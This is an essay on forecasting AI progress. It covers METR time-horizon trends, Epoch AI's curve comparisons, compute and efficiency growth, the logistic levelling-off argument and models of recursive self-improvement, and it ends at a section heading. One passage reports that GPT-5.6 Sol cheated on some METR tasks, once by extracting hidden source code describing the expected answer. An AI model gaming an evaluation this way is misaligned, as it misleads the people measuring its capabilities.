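When a trend is fitted to only four models, leaving one out can make a year of ordinary progress look like a slowdown or a sharp acceleration. METR's January table has new time horizons for four models that set records in 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February (60 minutes), o3 in April (121), GPT-5 in August (214) and Opus 4.5 in November (320). A straight line through the logarithms of these horizons gives a doubling time of 120 days. The doubling time is 158 days without Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 95 days without Opus 4.5.

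METR's trend before 2023 is thinner still, because it rests on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR has not run on the newer tasks. Their horizons also come from very short tasks. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called the numbers before 2024 flaky, because it is hard to time people accurately on tasks that take seconds, and preferred to plan around the cleaner trend since then, which doubles about every four months. If that is right, four months still describes recent progress well, but we know less about how slow earlier progress was.

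**The starting year.** In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 so far. ryan_greenblatt had thought it possible that horizons would reach eight hours by that month. GPT-5 reached a little over two, so progress seemed somewhat faster than before, but not dramatically so. By January 2026, METR's figure for 2024 and 2025 together, on the same older tasks, was 109 days. That is shorter than the August figure for either year, and it means growth at nearly twice the long-run rate. Models released in between must account for some of the gap, and the choice of which models and dates to include for the rest.

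Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people have little effect on METR's doubling time. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even if only a couple of people completed the task or someone guessed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

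Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such shifts can leave the growth rate unchanged. If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper.

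An error that grows with task length, however, would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would cause such an error. Stronger people finish sooner, so the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate the newest models. Suppose the long tasks take an ordinary expert twice as long as METR's figures, while the figures for the short tasks are correct. The comparison of GPT-4 with Opus 4.5 would then include one more doubling over the same 32 months, and the doubling time would fall from 5.0 months to 4.3. The January set has human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks, so an error of that size is plausible, but it could also lengthen the doubling time.

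### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well growth curves predicted the capabilities of later models, which is a harder test than METR's check of how well they fit past ones. Epoch AI used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from the WeirdML benchmark.

It fitted eight curves to each. In the equations below, y is the measure and t is time in years. The last column shows each curve converted into METR's hours.

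| Curve | Equation | Meaning for the time horizon in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + b·t | Exponential |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Two exponentials, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a break | One exponential, or a change to another |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Super-exponential, with a very gentle bend |
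| Quadratic | y = a + b·t + c·t² | Super-exponential, finite on every date |
| Power law | y = a + b·(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | Super-exponential, finite on every date |
| Exponential | y = a + b·exp(c·t) | Double-exponential |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t0 − t) | Infinite at t0 |

For METR's data, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added the next model, refitted and predicted again, until the record ended. The main score was each curve's typical error on models released in the six months after the last one used in the fit. Epoch AI chose this window in advance, as long enough to test a real forecast but short enough for the limited record. The broad conclusions held across four ways of selecting the data, such as taking only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google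 DeepMind.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index, the single straight line did badly and the reasoning split did best. Epoch AI tested whether the reasoning split stayed first when it dropped one model at a time (or a tenth of the record, for daily data). On each measure, several of the accelerating curves performed about as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

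The reasoning split also relied on hindsight. Epoch AI gave reasoning models their own trend line in 2026, when it already knew that they mattered. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw that line and no data points to fit it to. The label is also imprecise, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Over the same few months, developers began to use much more reinforcement learning, let models spend more computation on each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning, so we can't separate the effects of these changes by date.

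Epoch AI also did not try ordinary hyperbolic growth in hours, in which the logarithm of the time horizon rises as −ln(t* − t). The *AI 2027* curve has this form, which the quadratic approximates reasonably well over a few years of data. The hyperbola in the table makes the logarithm infinite at a finite date and bends more sharply than hyperbolic growth in hours. So a poor score for the hyperbola would have been only weak evidence against the *AI 2027* forecast.

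WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, was the exception. A single straight line predicted best on this index, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that the format may explain this. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under such tight limits. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

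Progress on WeirdML was steady, but it may already have been fast before the first reasoning model. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, converts scores into hours of human work and estimates 24 minutes for GPT-4 (June 2023) and 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), a doubling about every five months. The intervals are wide (4 to 51 minutes for GPT-4), and the human times are language models' guesses, so this is a hint at most. But it suggests that the steady trend is less reassuring than it would be if it only meant that reasoning models made no difference.

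The three measures that accelerated are less independent than they look, because they all lean towards programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes it easiest for developers to use reinforcement learning there. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Together, the three measures are good evidence that progress sped up on easily checked tasks, but much weaker evidence that it sped up in AI capability generally.

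### One break or continuous acceleration

METR's January doubling times fall from 196 days to 131 to 89 as the starting year of the fit moves from 2019 to 2023 to 2024. Either continuous acceleration or a single break in 2024 could produce this pattern. With a single break, the fit from 2019 would average five slow years with two fast ones, the fit from 2023 would average one slow year with two fast ones, and the fit from 2024 would include only fast years.

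METR's data show little sign that the doubling time has kept falling since 2024, which is a better test of super-exponential progress. The January figure for models since 2024 was 89 days, the four record-setting models of 2025 give 120, and the November 2026 figure is about 110. These figures come from different tasks and overlapping periods, so they do not show that progress has slowed. But if doublings were rapidly getting shorter, the latest figure should be the lowest.

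A gentler acceleration could easily go undetected in measurements this noisy. Suppose the time horizon doubled every 7 months until the start of 2024 and has doubled every 3.6 months since. If a smooth quadratic curve were fitted to the logarithm of that time horizon from the start of 2021 to the end of 2026, the time horizons it gave would never differ from the original ones by more than 37%, and would differ by 23% at the end of 2026. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single model, which typically has an interval from about half the central estimate to more than double it.

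The doubling time stays at 3.6 months (110 days) on the kinked line, while on the smooth curve it falls from 111 days in mid-2025 to 90 days at the end of 2026. But leaving one model out of the 2025 fit moved the doubling time by 25 days or more, so a difference of 20 days is too small to detect. If both curves continued, the smooth one would be 2.4 times as high by the end of 2027 and 26 times as high by the end of 2029. The 2027 gap is about the size of the error on one model, and several good measurements in a row could detect it. Those measurements would require tasks several times longer than a working week, with reliable data on how long humans take to complete them.

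Some evidence from outside the time-horizon series points to a second speed-up. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times).

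Another example comes from tests in which models must answer without writing out any reasoning. *Think Fast* used models from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast the time horizon under this restriction. Its median forecast was that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* later put that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tests were nearly too easy to measure the model, and the full range was 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes is ahead of the 2028 forecast. This shows that a trend based on seven years of data can fail within months. However, since this is only one model, the result could be a jump like the one that reasoning models made in 2024, after which growth returns to a steady rate.

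The answer also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both steps are tenfold. If time horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, each doubling therefore covers a larger increase in difficulty than the last. Steady exponential growth in time horizons would then appear as acceleration on a chart of task difficulty, even if METR's own trend line stayed straight.

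## What sustains the trend and what could end it

Developers have kept time horizons growing largely by multiplying the inputs to each new model, such as money and chips. They cannot keep multiplying these by the same factor forever, and the most common argument that growth will level off starts from this limit. Another argument, based only on the measurements, is that METR's data already showed growth levelling off by the end of 2025.

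### How fast the inputs are growing

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six times), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on November 5. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 arithmetic operations.

Most of the growth in compute comes from spending. The cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Together, these would increase compute 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the measured growth.

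Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Genewein and colleagues put this gain at about threefold a year, roughly twice the pace of improvements in chips, and cite a newer estimate of sixfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold. For the largest models, training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency at least threefold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows at least 15-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues prefer a cautious figure of about tenfold because they assume slower growth in investment.

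| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 5× | 5 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× | 25 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | 20 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3× to 6× | 5 to 8 months |

The table omits reinforcement learning because developers publish too little about it to estimate a comparable growth rate. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is one of the most likely causes of the faster progress since 2024.

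### Why exponential inputs can give steady gains

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. A typical one has the form

error = c·C^(−α)

where C is training compute, c is a constant and α is a small positive number. If α is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, ten times the compute reduces the error by 11%. The next tenfold increase reduces what is left by another 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute. A developer who increases compute tenfold every year therefore gets the same modest percentage improvement every year.

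The ECI shows a similar pattern, in which exponential growth in compute has produced linear growth in scores. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, each tenfold increase corresponds to about 12 more points.

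In hours, the same progress is exponential. Whitfill and colleagues argue that the time horizon follows a power law:

h = k·(A·C)^γ

Here C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods and k is a constant. In the data on OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, a little over threefold a year. If methods improved about as fast, γ is about 0.5, and doubling the time horizon takes four times the effective compute. Returns diminish, but each doubling takes the same multiple of effective compute, so exponential growth in effective compute still produces exponential growth in the time horizon, with a longer doubling time.

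Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the training methods are the same and only the compute differs. On a logarithmic chart, the time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation. The line flattened slightly at the top. Correcting for larger models having too little training data for their size removed some of the flattening and raised the share of variation explained to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive, because most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks and the test covered only two families.

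### Which limits are nearest

The first limit may be the length of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. A run longer than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, frontier training runs would reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

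The supply of chips would then become the main constraint. The AI chips sold each quarter add 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier, down from about six times in 2023. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power because the leading companies have taken a rising share of it. The largest runs perform about 3.6 times as many operations per second as those a year earlier, so their share of the world's capacity doubles roughly every two years. At that rate, a run that used a quarter of all capacity would need all of it four years later. Epoch AI thinks the top companies may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total production.

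Speeding up total production would be expensive. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI says a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. The cost of individual training runs is also a problem. If that cost grows 3.5-fold a year, a developer who spends $1 billion on a run would spend $150 billion on one four years later.

Electricity and construction limit how quickly developers can turn money into computing power. The largest AI data centres use nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the largest site's computing power would grow about 2.2-fold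 a year, so developers would have to spread training runs over several sites to increase training compute fivefold a year. Even so, Epoch AI expects the trends in compute, power and cost to continue through 2030.

The data limit is the hardest one to put a date on. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of good text by training models on data the models generate themselves, by acting in simulations or in the real world. But they consider it just as possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. Newsroom America's account of METR's November results notes that reinforcement learning is also harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Developers could therefore run short of suitable tasks before they run short of chips.

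### How much slower compute would slow time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues have published the most explicit estimate. In their model, methods improve through experiments, and experiments need compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments. Because β is positive, each percentage gain in efficiency is harder to get than the last, so a steady rate of improvement requires ever more experiments. Over time, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total compute, the growth rates of C, A and the time horizon are all proportional to the growth rate of total compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

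OpenAI projects that growth in its compute spending will slow from about 2028. Under this rule, models would then reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer for harder targets because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown begins.

These dates are already outdated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, and a working month is about 167 hours, or two more doublings. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon in early 2028. It would take until 2033 only if the doubling time lengthened to about three years.

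The dates also rely on growth in time horizons being a fixed multiple of growth in compute, which cannot be strictly true. Time horizons began growing roughly twice as fast in 2024, but Epoch AI's figures for training compute show no similar change. Compute may still determine the growth rate between such changes, and the rule remains useful for estimating how a slowdown in compute growth would affect time horizons if nothing else changed.

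The severity of the slowdown would depend mainly on whether methods kept improving without more compute. The table starts from the current doubling time of about 3.6 months, which Faisal reports from METR's latest results, and uses the power law with the same γ throughout. One column assumes that methods improve threefold a year regardless of compute, and the other uses Whitfill and colleagues' rule.

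| Growth in training compute | Doubling time if methods keep improving | Doubling time if methods slow with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5× (current rate) | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 3.6× (runs stop getting longer) | 4.1 months | 4.5 months |
| 2.5× (no faster than chip supply) | 4.8 months | 6.3 months |
| 1.5× (spending stops growing) | 6.5 months | 14 months |

Suppose spending stopped growing at the end of 2026, when the time horizon was 40 hours. By the end of 2029, the time horizon would be almost a year of full-time work if methods kept improving, and about six weeks if their improvement slowed along with growth in compute. At the current pace, it would be about 20 years. Without growth in spending, the time horizon would still grow exponentially, but more slowly, because chips and methods would still get better.

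The second column assumes that compute is the only bottleneck in research. The paper acknowledges that this rules out a feedback loop in which AI does the research (discussed in the next section). Adding human researchers to the model doesn't change the result as long as growth in their number slows along with growth in compute.

### Reinforcement learning as a one-time boost

If the time horizon began growing faster without a matching change in compute, something else must have changed. An early-2026 essay, *METR Time Horizons*, attributes the speedup to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, which it argues cannot last.

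When the first reasoning models came out, reinforcement learning used a small part of the compute budget, so developers could increase it many times over without increasing the total much. Suppose it starts at 1% of the budget and grows 25-fold a year while the budget grows fivefold. Its share would be 5% after one year, 25% after two, and an impossible 125% after three. From some point in the third year, it can grow no faster than the whole budget, and the extra progress ends. The essay predicted that this would happen in 2026 or 2027, and that time horizons would then go back to doubling every seven months.

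The boost would leave a permanent gain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months gives a time horizon about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months. Models would then advance at the old rate but stay about two years ahead of the old trend. The essay adds that developers made this gain without increasing compute any faster than before, so progress seems to depend less on compute than people had thought. Developers might therefore find another method that does the same, which makes the one-time-boost argument less reassuring to someone hoping for a slowdown.

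ryan_greenblatt observed in August 2025 that large increases in reinforcement learning, along with several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, had produced somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps. That fits a boost spread over many releases, but it also fits a lasting change in the growth rate.

The 80% time horizon gave some early support to the argument. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed it as 25 minutes for GPT-5, compared with 20 minutes for o3 four months earlier, a pace of about one doubling a year. A comment on *METR Time Horizons* similarly described the 80% chart as showing little progress after GPT-4, a rapid rise as reinforcement learning grew, and a return to the earlier slope after o3.

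Later estimates do not show growth in the 80% horizon slowing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted ECI scores into time horizons and estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is six doublings in 13 months from GPT-5's 25 minutes. This horizon was not measured directly, and Naam presents it as an example of how far such charts exceed what AI achieves in companies' own work. But the ECI scores would not have risen enough to produce it if progress on tests had returned to its old pace.

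The 50% horizon allows a more direct check. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes in November 2025. From there, the horizon would reach about 53 hours in a year if it kept doubling every 3.5 months, 16 hours if the doubling time immediately returned to seven months, and about 29 hours if the growth rate fell evenly between those two paces over the year. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in slightly less than a year. That rules out an immediate return fairly well, but the measurements are too noisy to distinguish 29 hours from 40. The ECI also stayed on its trend of 14 points a year up to November 2026. The boost had not visibly faded by then, although a gradual decline could have begun, and the essay did not forecast a full return to the old pace before 2027.

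### The statistical case for levelling off

Ge and colleagues argued that growth would level off, using only the trend in METR's data and no information about chips or budgets. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that had set records on METR's chart, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had tried a logistic curve in its original paper and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found one on June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

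Their second model is the product of two technologies described earlier:

h = g1·b·(1 + g2·r)

Here b is the S-curve for the basic language model, r is the S-curve for reasoning training (zero for models without it), and g1 and g2 are constants. In the best fit, the basic model's curve inflects on November 21, 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview came out, and the reasoning curve inflects on June 6, 2026. The formula multiplies the parts on the assumption that reasoning training is useless without a strong basic model and makes a strong one much better.

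They also proved a theorem about what happens when many S-curves multiply. Take k technologies whose inflection points are evenly spaced, α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − k·α)

Here x is time, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula. The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each factor grows at a rate of about 1 long before its inflection, exactly 1/2 at the inflection and almost 0 long afterwards. The growth rate of f is therefore roughly the number of technologies that have not yet matured. With five technologies, it starts near 5, falls by about 1 around each inflection and ends near 0.

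Before the first inflection, f is an ordinary exponential. Between the first and last inflections, f still grows quickly, but its logarithm bends gently downwards, and in noisy data the bend could easily look like a straight line. After the last inflection, f is within a factor of four of its ceiling. Someone who looked only at f would see years of rapid growth and then a plateau, with little warning.

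The theorem assumes a fixed number of technologies. If a new one appears each time an old one matures, the number of technologies still improving stays the same, and so does the growth rate. If new ones appear faster than old ones mature, growth is super-exponential. Stacked S-curves can therefore produce any of the shapes under discussion, depending on how often breakthroughs come.

### Why the logistic fit was fragile

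Ge and colleagues fitted and scored their curves on the same 15 models, which they list as a limitation. Of the three curves they compared, the logistic fitted best but was the first to fail. Its root-mean-square error against the measured time horizons was about 5 minutes, compared with 14 minutes for the two-part model and 18 for METR's exponential.

One reason is that Ge and colleagues measured errors in raw minutes. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4's time horizon was 5.4 minutes and GPT-5's was 137. A 10% error on GPT-5 therefore adds over six times as much squared error as a 100% error on GPT-4. The last few models largely determine a curve fitted this way, and the first five years, when the horizon grew from seconds to minutes, barely affect it. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon instead, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing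 the two fits in raw minutes is unfair to METR's.

A ceiling is also hard to detect from early data. METR rejects logistic fits because, when all the data come from the left side of the curve, small changes in them can produce very different ceilings. A logistic curve at 5% of its ceiling is 5% below the exponential it started out as, and at 20% of its ceiling it is 20% below. It is a factor of two below only at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and that gap is about the size of the error on METR's estimate for a single recent model. A forecaster would need many good measurements to detect the ceiling before then.

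*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes a firmer version of the argument. It keeps the claim about the inflection point and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. By the time of the conference, newer models had already provided a test of the claim.

### How the two forecasts turned out

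Doubling the height of the paper's logistic curve at its inflection gives a good estimate of the ceiling, which the paper does not state. The inflection falls between the releases of o3 and Grok 4, for which tdo listed time horizons of 92 and 110 minutes at the time, so the ceiling is between 3.1 and 3.7 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in the fit, exceeded the ceiling. METR published a time horizon of nearly five hours for it on December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. One noisy measurement was not enough to refute the curve, but the results for later models were. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours was more than three times the ceiling, and even the low end of the interval Cotra gave, 5.3 hours, was above it.

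METR's new tasks had also raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 minutes to 214. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion gives at most 5.7 hours, which is within Opus 4.6's interval. But Claude Mythos Preview's interval starts at 8.5 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of 40 hours is seven times the adjusted ceiling. The June 2025 inflection is therefore inconsistent with these results under any reasonable allowance for error.

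The two-part model lasted longer. It follows METR's seven-month exponential until about July 3, 2026 and then falls below it. In June, this predicted slowdown could have seemed to be coming true, because Mythos Preview was measured at 16 hours or more in May and METR (2026) then put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours.

But GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. Counting those attempts as successes would have raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure. Excluding them didn't solve the problem, because it removed all the data on several of the longest tasks. Results near the top of a test tend to bunch together whether or not models are still improving, so this apparent plateau was weak evidence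 of a real one.

In November, METR used harder tasks to measure GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at 40 hours. That was at least twice what an exponential with a seven-month doubling time implied. The two-part model was even further off, because its forecast had fallen below that exponential by then.

### How long breakthroughs can keep coming

The failed dates don't refute the paper's central claim. Ge and colleagues say that growth will level off unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave others to judge how likely that is. There is little sign that such a breakthrough happened in 2026 and kept the trend going. The ECI stayed on the line it had followed since September 2024, so a simpler explanation is that reasoning training could still produce more gains than the fit suggested.

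The exception for new breakthroughs also makes the theory hard to test. If any continued growth can be attributed to a new breakthrough, no measurement can contradict the theory. A real test would require someone to define in advance what counts as a breakthrough, or to predict how soon existing methods will stop producing gains.

Progress also may not depend on a few large breakthroughs. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past gains in efficiency to the accumulation of many small changes, rather than to rare inventions such as the transformer, the design behind current language models. Progress that comes from hundreds of small improvements is less likely to stop suddenly than progress that comes from two or three large ones. But small improvements can also become harder to find, and the faster progress since 2024 looks more like the effect of one large change than any other part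 of the record does.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay replying to the logistic fit, uses the airspeed record to show what happens when breakthroughs stop. The record rose through several generations of technology, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, each of which improved until it reached its physical limits. The last generation reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, and the record has stood ever since. An engineer who understood ramjets could have predicted the limit, but nobody could have predicted it by fitting a curve to the record during the turbojet years.

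The essay also lists forecasters who predicted the end of a trend too early. Official energy forecasts showed the growth of solar power levelling off year after year, but it continued. United Nations projections were wrong in the same way about falling birth rates. Every such trend must end at some point, but that is no reason to think it is ending now.

For someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend, the essay recommends assuming that it will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

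t/(T + t)

In the rule, T is the time since the trend last changed. The growth rate changed in 2024, so T is about two and a half years, and the chance of another change within two years is 44%. The essay instead sets T at seven years because AI progress has been rapid since about 2019, which gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

The trend could slow down or speed up. The nine-month limit on training runs and the slower growth of chip supply are reasons to expect a slowdown. The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI systems have begun to do some of the research that produces better methods, so breakthroughs may no longer depend on people alone.

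## How AI that does AI research could make growth super-exponential

Designing AI is intellectual work, so an AI that was good enough at it could design a better AI. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". In the same argument, quoted at length in *Technological Singularity*, he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century.

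Good's argument was verbal. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, turned the idea into two equations:

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

dc/dt = R·x

Here x is how much computing power a dollar buys, and c is the size of the computer science community, including AI researchers. A is a constant, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. In the first equation, the growth rate of x is proportional to c. With people alone, x was doubling about every four years. Once AI had doubled the size of the community, x would double every two years. AI researchers would then get cheaper faster, and c would become infinite on a finite date.

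If each year's spending were a tenth of what it would cost at the start to match the whole human community, the equations would reach infinity in about 11 years. Solomonoff took this as a sign that they would fail before then, but he still thought at least hundredfold growth in those 11 years was very likely.

The first equation overstates growth because it implies that a fixed amount of research always doubles computing power, however many doublings have come before. Chipmakers have needed more and more researchers for each doubling. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" partly for this reason. The difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them, or research may depend on something that AI cannot supply. A feedback loop alone does not guarantee an explosion. *What if automating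 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which have long powered better tools for designing chips without causing an explosion.

### When human history was hyperbolic

A similar loop, with people in place of AI, sped up growth for thousands of years. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Better technology then lets the land feed more people. Under these assumptions, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with e = 1.

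Kremer's data roughly fit this. Around 10,000 BC, a population of about 4 million grew by 0.0045% a year. In the 1960s, a population of about 3 billion grew by 2% a year. The population was about 750 times as large, and its growth rate was about 450 times as high. Kremer also found that among societies isolated from one another, those that started with more people developed technology faster.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the population curve and predicted, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The pattern ended long before that date. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and later fell by half. As people became richer, they had fewer children, so more output raised incomes instead of adding potential inventors, which broke the loop.

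Roodman fitted a super-exponential curve with random shocks to world economic output since 10,000 BC, and its median date for infinite output was 2047. The curve fits the period well overall, but output grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicts from earlier data, and since 1990 it has grown more slowly than predicted. The earliest figures are also little better than guesses. The first is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. A few exponentials with breaks between them might describe this history as well as one hyperbola does.

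AI could restore the link between economic output and the number of researchers. A company can use its revenue to buy chips and run more copies of an AI researcher, without waiting the twenty years a person takes to grow up. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

### A model with diminishing returns

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI did all AI research and the number of chips stayed fixed, so that only software improved. In its simplest example, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and the ideas in two papers make it possible to run two systems on the same chips. The number of systems therefore takes two months to double for the first time.

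Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two systems need three months to write six papers, and four systems need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two systems finish it in a month and a half. If every later doubling also takes 50% more papers than the one before, the doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but growth accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

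The general version needs two equations. Let S be the level of AI software, scaled so that doubling S doubles the research that a fixed number of chips can do. Let E be the cumulative research effort, meaning the total of all research to date. Then

S = E^r

dE/dt = k·S

The first equation describes the returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative effort doubles the software r times. In the second equation, AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to S. The constant k depends on the number of chips.

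From the first equation, the percentage growth rate of S is r times that of E. The growth rate of E is k·S/E, and E equals S^(1/r), so

growth rate of S = r·k·S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. This is hyperbolic growth, with e equal to 1 − 1/r. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time, and the total time for all the doublings converges to about nine times the length of the first. At an r of 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer, and the total time grows without limit. Curve B, the hyperbolic example in which each doubling takes 10% less time, corresponds to an r of just under 1.2. The table measures time in units of the first doubling.

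| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | 1,023 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 24.6 | no limit |
| 1 | the same | 10 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 | 3.4 |

A high r does not cause explosive growth unless AI also supplies the research effort. Forethought cites estimates of r between 5 and 7 for computer hardware. Hardware progress has been fast for decades but not explosive, because people did most of the research.

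Progress can be fast even if r is low. Forethought estimates that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guesses that full automation would cut this to a month or two because millions of automated researchers would join the work. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months. Growth would speed up when automation arrived and then slow down, so a forecaster who saw only the speed-up could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

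### What is the value of r?

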